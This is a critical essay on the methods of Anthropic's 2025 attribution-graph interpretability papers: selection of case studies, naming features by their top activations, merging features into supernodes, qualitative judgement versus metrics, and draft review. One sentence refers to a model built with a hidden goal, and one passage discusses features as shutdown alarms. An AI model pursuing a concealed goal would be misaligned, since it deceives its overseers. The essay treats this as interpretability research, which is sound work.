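The search has lowered the risk from 10 percent to about 7.7 percent. The real miss rate could be lower or higher, and published successes can't show which.

As a precaution, the team tried to run the follow-up experiments only after settling on a case. This should prevent a subtler kind of selection, in which researchers test many candidates and publish those whose interventions happened to work. But there is no public log of the order of events, so readers have to take the team's word for it.

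Lindsey and colleagues also acknowledge a second weakness. They value graphs over probes because graphs can reveal mechanisms that nobody would have guessed. They say their graphs did this, but call that judgment subjective because they did not preregister their hypotheses or perform a blinded comparison.

Each investigator could easily have preregistered the mechanism they expected by writing it down and filing it with a date before computing a graph. The poem case would then have included proof that the team expected improvisation. The only record of that expectation is the paper that reports it was wrong. A blinded comparison would have taken more work. One group could have guessed the mechanisms without graphs, another could have used graphs, and judges could have scored the answers without knowing which group wrote them.

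The team argues reasonably that such a contest would be harder for the guessers than it sounds. Even when the broad mechanism is unsurprising, someone still has to guess its details to form a complete hypothesis to test. Lindsey and colleagues concede that a program could find some of these details, such as the layer where a step happens, by trying every possibility.

In the companion paper, Ameisen and colleagues partly remedy this by publishing graphs for a random sample of the prompts behind their averages. One prompt is a fragment of a patent about optical fibres that the model continues with "coupled", and another is a scrap of dialogue that ends in "Good luck". Anyone can open these graphs and see how readable an ordinary one is. However, they come from the research model 18L, and nobody recorded whether each one gave satisfying insight. Having a few outsiders judge that for a hundred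 random graphs would give a better estimate than "about a quarter".

### What to call a feature

Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post by a researcher from an earlier sparse autoencoder (SAE) project, objects that such a name can be wrong about most of what the feature does.

The critic's example is the best-known feature in Templeton and colleagues' 2024 paper, a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of Claude with this feature turned far up. The feature clearly relates to the bridge when it is most active. But Anthropic also had a model rate how relevant the text was at each level of activity, and the median text that activated the feature at all was rated "irrelevant". The critic estimated by eye from Anthropic's plot that the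 name fits less than 10 percent of the feature's activations, and compared using it to calling water "the drowning liquid".

Whether this is a problem depends on how the feature is used. Somebody who wants to change a model's behaviour can turn a feature up far beyond its normal range, where its name is accurate. Using a feature as an alarm is harder, because a system that shut a model down whenever the code-error feature was active would react to many texts with no errors in them. A higher threshold would reduce these false alarms, but the system would miss some real errors.

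The 10 percent figure is a rough reading of one plot for one feature, so it should not be applied to dictionaries in general. The Arabic feature from 2023, for example, was active mostly on Arabic script. The critic suggested tests that would show how other features compare. One is to search a body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and see how often the feature is active on it. Another is to print, beside each group of examples on a feature's page, the share of all activations that the group represents. The first resembles the sensitivity analysis Joshua Batson developed in 2023, so the team knew how to do such a test. But this kind of test is slow, and it requires a concept that is easy to detect by other means.

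The replies under the post came from other readers. One, a coauthor of the critic's earlier work, agreed that the strongest examples are a poor basis for a name but argued that strong activity should count for more, because removing weak activity harms the model's predictions less. If $f(x)$ is the feature's activity on token $x$ and $G$ is the set of tokens that fit the name, the commenter's measure is

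$$\frac{\sum_{x \in G} f(x)}{\sum_{x} f(x)}$$

Suppose that 10 percent of the active tokens fit the name and have an activity of 10, while the rest have an activity of 1. The name then fits 10 percent of the active tokens by a simple count, but 53 percent when each token is weighted by its activity. Nobody in the exchange calculated the weighted figure for the real feature.

The reply defends the name well as a description of strong activity, but not as a description of the whole feature, because, as the commenter acknowledged, weak activity still affects the model. As a compromise, the critic then suggested that people ignore any feature below about half its maximum. That would make the names more reliable, but it would be useful only if enough tokens have some feature above that level, and the critic did not know how many do.

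Ameisen and colleagues later accepted much of the objection. They write that weak activity often mixes several meanings, and that human interpretations of features are typically "much too coarse" to explain exactly when the features are active. Their feature pages include examples from several levels of activity, down to nearly zero. These examples help a careful reader, but a page that samples the levels evenly can still fail to show how common weak activity is.

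In an attribution graph, a feature's name only has to describe what the feature contributes on one prompt. In the Dallas example, one of the features grouped under the name "Texas" responds to law and government in Texas. The short name is adequate there because the law has little to do with the answer "Austin". On a prompt about Texas courts, it would omit the feature's connection to law and government, which is the part that matters. It is therefore risky to reuse a name from one case study in another.

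The critic also tested whether larger dictionaries keep the features of smaller ones. The 2024 paper lists 22 additional safety-relevant features from the dictionary with 1 million features, and the critic found counterparts for seven of them among the features listed from the dictionary with 34 million. The fifteen without a match included "political revolution" and "phishing or spoofing attacks." A commenter pointed out that nobody had claimed the lists were complete, and was 80 percent confident that a search of the larger dictionary would turn up at least some of the missing features. The critic agreed that this was plausible. The count compares only what people happened to find in two searches, so it doesn't establish that dictionary learning finds a different set of concepts each time. Only someone with access to the full dictionaries could tell whether the features themselves were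 missing.

### Which features to merge

A supernode gives one name to several features, so any doubt about the features' names also applies to the supernode. Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, have similar effects on the output or have similar connections, and they choose among these criteria based on the claim they want to make about the mechanism. They also generally want the features in a supernode to promote one another and to push later features in the same direction.

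These rules allow a supernode to include features that seem out of place. To explain how 18L completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", the researchers made a supernode for Michael Jordan and other celebrities. It includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". They included it because it has a relevant role on this prompt. That choice is defensible, but a reader who sees only the finished diagram would not suspect that the supernode contains such a feature.

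The grouping also changes the numbers in the diagram. To calculate the arrow from a source group $S$ to a target group $T$, the software takes a weighted average over the target's members:

$$w_{S \to T} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} e_t \sum_{s \in S} A_{ts}}{\sum_{t \in T} e_t}$$

Here $A_{ts}$ is the share of feature $t$'s input that comes from feature $s$, and $e_t$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes from outside its own group. Imagine a target group with two members. The first gets all its input from outside the group, 60 percent of it from the source. The second gets 80 percent of its input from the first member and 10 percent from the source. The arrow between the groups is then

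$$\frac{1 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.1}{1 + 0.2} \approx 0.52$$

If the researcher had kept the two features separate, the diagram would have had one strong arrow of 0.6 and one weak arrow of 0.1. Neither version is false, but the merged one suggests a single step in the model's reasoning, while the other suggests a chain of two steps.

Ameisen and colleagues call the grouping of features into supernodes "inherently somewhat subjective". They did not measure how coherent their supernodes are and leave readers to check this in the published graphs. They also chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out necessary but dull features, such as those for "this is a math problem".

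To check the grouping, two people could independently group the same pruned graph, which the interface would make easy, and compare the results. If they agreed on most of the main supernodes, it would matter much less who had drawn the published ones. If they didn't, the published diagrams would need a warning that the groups depend on who draws them. The team did fix the groups before the interventions, but that safeguard can't show whether a colleague would have drawn the same ones.

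### The case for trained judgement

Olah and Jermyn, two of the people who had done most of this judging, defended it in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* in March 2024. They argue that researchers in a young field should expect to rely more on observation than on measurement. They accept numbers where appropriate, but worry that people trained in mature sciences will measure too early.

Olah and Jermyn begin with Anscombe's quartet, four small sets of points that have the same averages, spread and correlation but look completely different on a plot. Any single number leaves out most of the information about a complicated object. Physicists can accept this because generations of physicists have worked out what the standard measurements mean. Interpretability researchers don't yet know whether "feature" is the right concept, so they can't be sure what a score for features measures. Olah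 and Jermyn think some papers define a metric, assume it tracks the property of interest and then measure it carefully, which looks rigorous but leaves the assumption, the weakest step, unexamined.

Their example from their own group is a sparsity penalty that looked promising until people read the features. The penalty, probably the one the 2024 paper mentions, was based on the tanh function, which grows quickly at first and then levels off.

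Olah and Jermyn also distinguish between testing hypotheses and finding them. A single measurement is useful for deciding between two well-defined theories, but much less useful when nobody has thought of the right one. A nineteenth-century physicist trying to explain the Sun's energy, for example, would never have heard of nuclear reactions. Researchers in that position need rich observations, which is also the reason Lindsey and colleagues give for preferring graphs to probes.

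To tell whether such an observation is real, Olah and Jermyn propose looking for a *signal of structure*, a pattern so detailed that neither chance nor the measuring instrument could have produced it. Their example is Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under a microscope. Hooke could have examined hundreds of dull objects and drawn only the cells, and the drawings would still show something real. If this is right, the selection objection is much weaker for the most striking results.

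But the argument holds only if the structure comes from the model, and Olah and Jermyn are careful about this. Some methods for highlighting the parts of an image that matter to a network produce detailed pictures, but most of the detail comes from the original image rather than the network. Olah and Jermyn also warn that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research.

By this standard, some of the 2025 cases are stronger than others. In the addition case, the plots of each feature's activity contained stripes and grids that no person had put there, though the team says some of the less important patterns might be artifacts of how the dictionary splits up the calculation. The diagram of the Dallas example is tidy partly because a person merged features to make it so. Its tidiness therefore isn't evidence of structure, and that evidence has to come from the interventions.

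### The case for measured tests

Even an expert who reads features all day can't know how often their own readings are wrong without counting. In 2023, Jermyn's blind scoring tested the impression that features are readable, using a comparison that could have failed. Measured tests are also harder to skew towards the result researchers hope for. For example, DeepMind decided to do less research on SAEs partly because of how they compared with simple probes.

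Two competent people can interpret the same number differently. Templeton and colleagues reported that for 82 percent of their features, the most similar neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less with the feature, and concluded that these features had no strongly correlated neuron. The critic of the Golden Gate label found 0.3 remarkably high. In a simulation with random numbers, the best match was below 0.02.

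Both interpretations make sense. A correlation of 0.3 is far beyond what independent random numbers would produce, but it means the neuron accounts for only about 9 percent (0.3 squared) of the variation in the feature's activity. The team had also read examples from the best-matching neurons for a random set of features and found almost no resemblance in meaning, which helped establish what the correlation meant.

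Choosing a metric is also a judgement. Ameisen and colleagues compared two graphs for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which 18L completes with "telephone".

| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

Completeness gives more credit for partial explanations than the replacement score does, so reporting only completeness would make the two designs look nearly equal. Ameisen and colleagues report both. They sensibly use such scores to track progress and flag prompts on which the method does badly, rather than as goals in themselves.

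In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues used the tanh penalty again, together with JumpReLU, to train their cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). They report that the combination modestly outperformed the alternatives on reconstruction error and sparsity, the kind of summary statistics that had misled the team before. This time they also used language models to score the features' interpretability and looked at early results in the graph interface. The negative judgment of 2024 therefore probably applied only to one set-up, and qualitative findings need repeating as much as numerical ones do.

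### How much interventions settle

Interventions are the 2025 papers' best answer to the charge of subjectivity, because the model's output doesn't depend on what a researcher hoped to see. For instance, swapping "Texas" features for "California" features tested a prediction that could have failed.

They are less decisive about details. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6 in the sum 36 + 59, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, but Haiku answered 91. The first result would have looked more convincing if published alone, but Ameisen and colleagues also report the miss and advise readers to take such numerology "with a grain of salt".

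The size of an effect is harder to predict than its direction. The sizes of the changes in the local replacement model and the original model differed more and more over later layers, and larger dictionaries did worse. On 20 prompts, however, a feature's calculated influence predicted the effect of removing it better than its activity or its direct connection to the output did, so the graphs are a fair guide to which features matter.

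Interventions are weak evidence on the naming objection. They usually push features well beyond their normal activity, where the critic did not dispute the names. Turning a feature up to ten times its maximum doesn't show what it does on ordinary texts where it is barely active. Intervening on a whole supernode also can't show that each member belongs there, since five well-chosen features could produce the effect while a sixth does nothing. Interventions on published cases also provide no evidence about the prompts the team gave up on.

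### What the cases show together

The last judgement is what to conclude from all the cases, and it is subject to the uncertainties of the other three. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that almost every prompt they investigated involved several mechanisms working in parallel, and that the model reuses abstract features in very different contexts. They also describe the model working backwards from a goal, a finding they base on two cases, the poem and the cosine problem.

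Some of their observations are more modest and perhaps more useful to other researchers. They often found features in late layers that are active just before a certain word and make that word *less* likely. One lowers the probability of "Austin" when "Austin" is the obvious answer. Another lowers the probability of "rabbit" but raises that of the fragments "ra" and "bit". The researchers suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, but they don't know exactly what the features do, why there are so many or why they appear only in late layers. Someone studying a single case would have had little reason to mention them.

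Descriptions of these patterns mostly use words like "often" and "several" instead of counts. The methods paper's evaluation had already produced hundreds of graphs, so someone could in principle have counted how many contain a feature of this kind, but a person would first have had to label the features.

Lindsey and colleagues make a stronger claim in their introduction than in their discussion. In the introduction, they report signs of primitive "metacognitive" circuits that let the model know the extent of its own knowledge. In the discussion, they say it is unclear whether the model has any deeper awareness of what it knows or is just guessing from how familiar a name looks. The second statement is closer to the evidence, which consists mainly of features for known and unknown names and the effects of changing them, but someone who reads only the introduction will miss it.

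Ameisen and colleagues also doubt such summaries for another reason. After seeing how intricate addition is, they suspect that broad labels like "unknown entity" and "harmful request" cover features with different, specialised roles. If so, a general account of how the model handles unfamiliar names may be accurate only in outline.

### Who read the drafts

The acknowledgements in both 2025 papers list the same 35 people as reviewers of an early version of the manuscript, without giving their affiliations. Some of the reviewers were close to the project. Nicholas Joseph had co-written Anthropic's 2023 paper, and Sam Marks had helped create the model with the hidden goal.

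Others had good reason to be critical. Six of the 35 (Arthur Conmy, János Kramár, Neel Nanda, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Rohin Shah and Lewis Smith) co-wrote, with two other people, the DeepMind update that reported disappointing results with SAEs the same month. One of those two, Callum McDougall, had co-written the Anthropic papers. Yaniv Nikankin was well placed to spot mistakes in the addition case because he had earlier argued that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rough rules, a claim the case confirms and extends.

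Readers of the draft could have challenged a name, an overconfident sentence or a missing comparison. They could also have looked through the graphs, if the team gave them access. But Haiku's weights are private, so reviewers outside Anthropic could not have run their own interventions. They also could not examine prompts the team had abandoned. Lindsey and colleagues say they used the feedback to improve the paper, but they did not publish the feedback, so outsiders can't tell which claims the reviewers doubted or whether anyone remained unconvinced. Anthropic published outside comments with its 2023 paper and its 2026 workspace paper, so readers can see where those commentators disagreed. Independent replication tests more than any draft review can, though outside groups had to do it on smaller models.

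### A review that need not speak for its authors

One of the 35 reviewers, Lee Sharkey, was the first author of "Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability" (2025), a review of the field's progress and unsolved problems. About 30 researchers from 18 organisations contributed, and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, combined their views on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. The review carries a notice that its perspectives do not necessarily reflect the views of any individual author or their institutions.

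In the notice, integration counts as separate work with its own author. Even if thirty experts each describe their speciality accurately, somebody still has to decide which problems come first, how much space each one gets and what to do when two contributors disagree. Apollo made those decisions. The author list therefore doesn't show that all 30 people agree with every sentence, or who holds a particular opinion.

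Read literally, the notice also covers Apollo's own researchers and Apollo as an institution, so the text could contain a ranking of problems that nobody involved fully believes. This is a reasonable compromise for getting so many organisations to collaborate on a survey of opinion, since they would probably never have agreed on one ranking. It would be much stranger in an experimental paper, where authors should be willing to endorse the claim that suppressing one feature changed the model's answer.

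The Anthropic papers have no such notice and use "we" throughout. The 27 authors, all from one company, may have agreed on how to describe metacognition, or most of them may have left it to a few colleagues. Readers could have learned which from a short note of dissent, like Nanda's comment about disagreements within his team after the DeepMind update, but not from a disclaimer.
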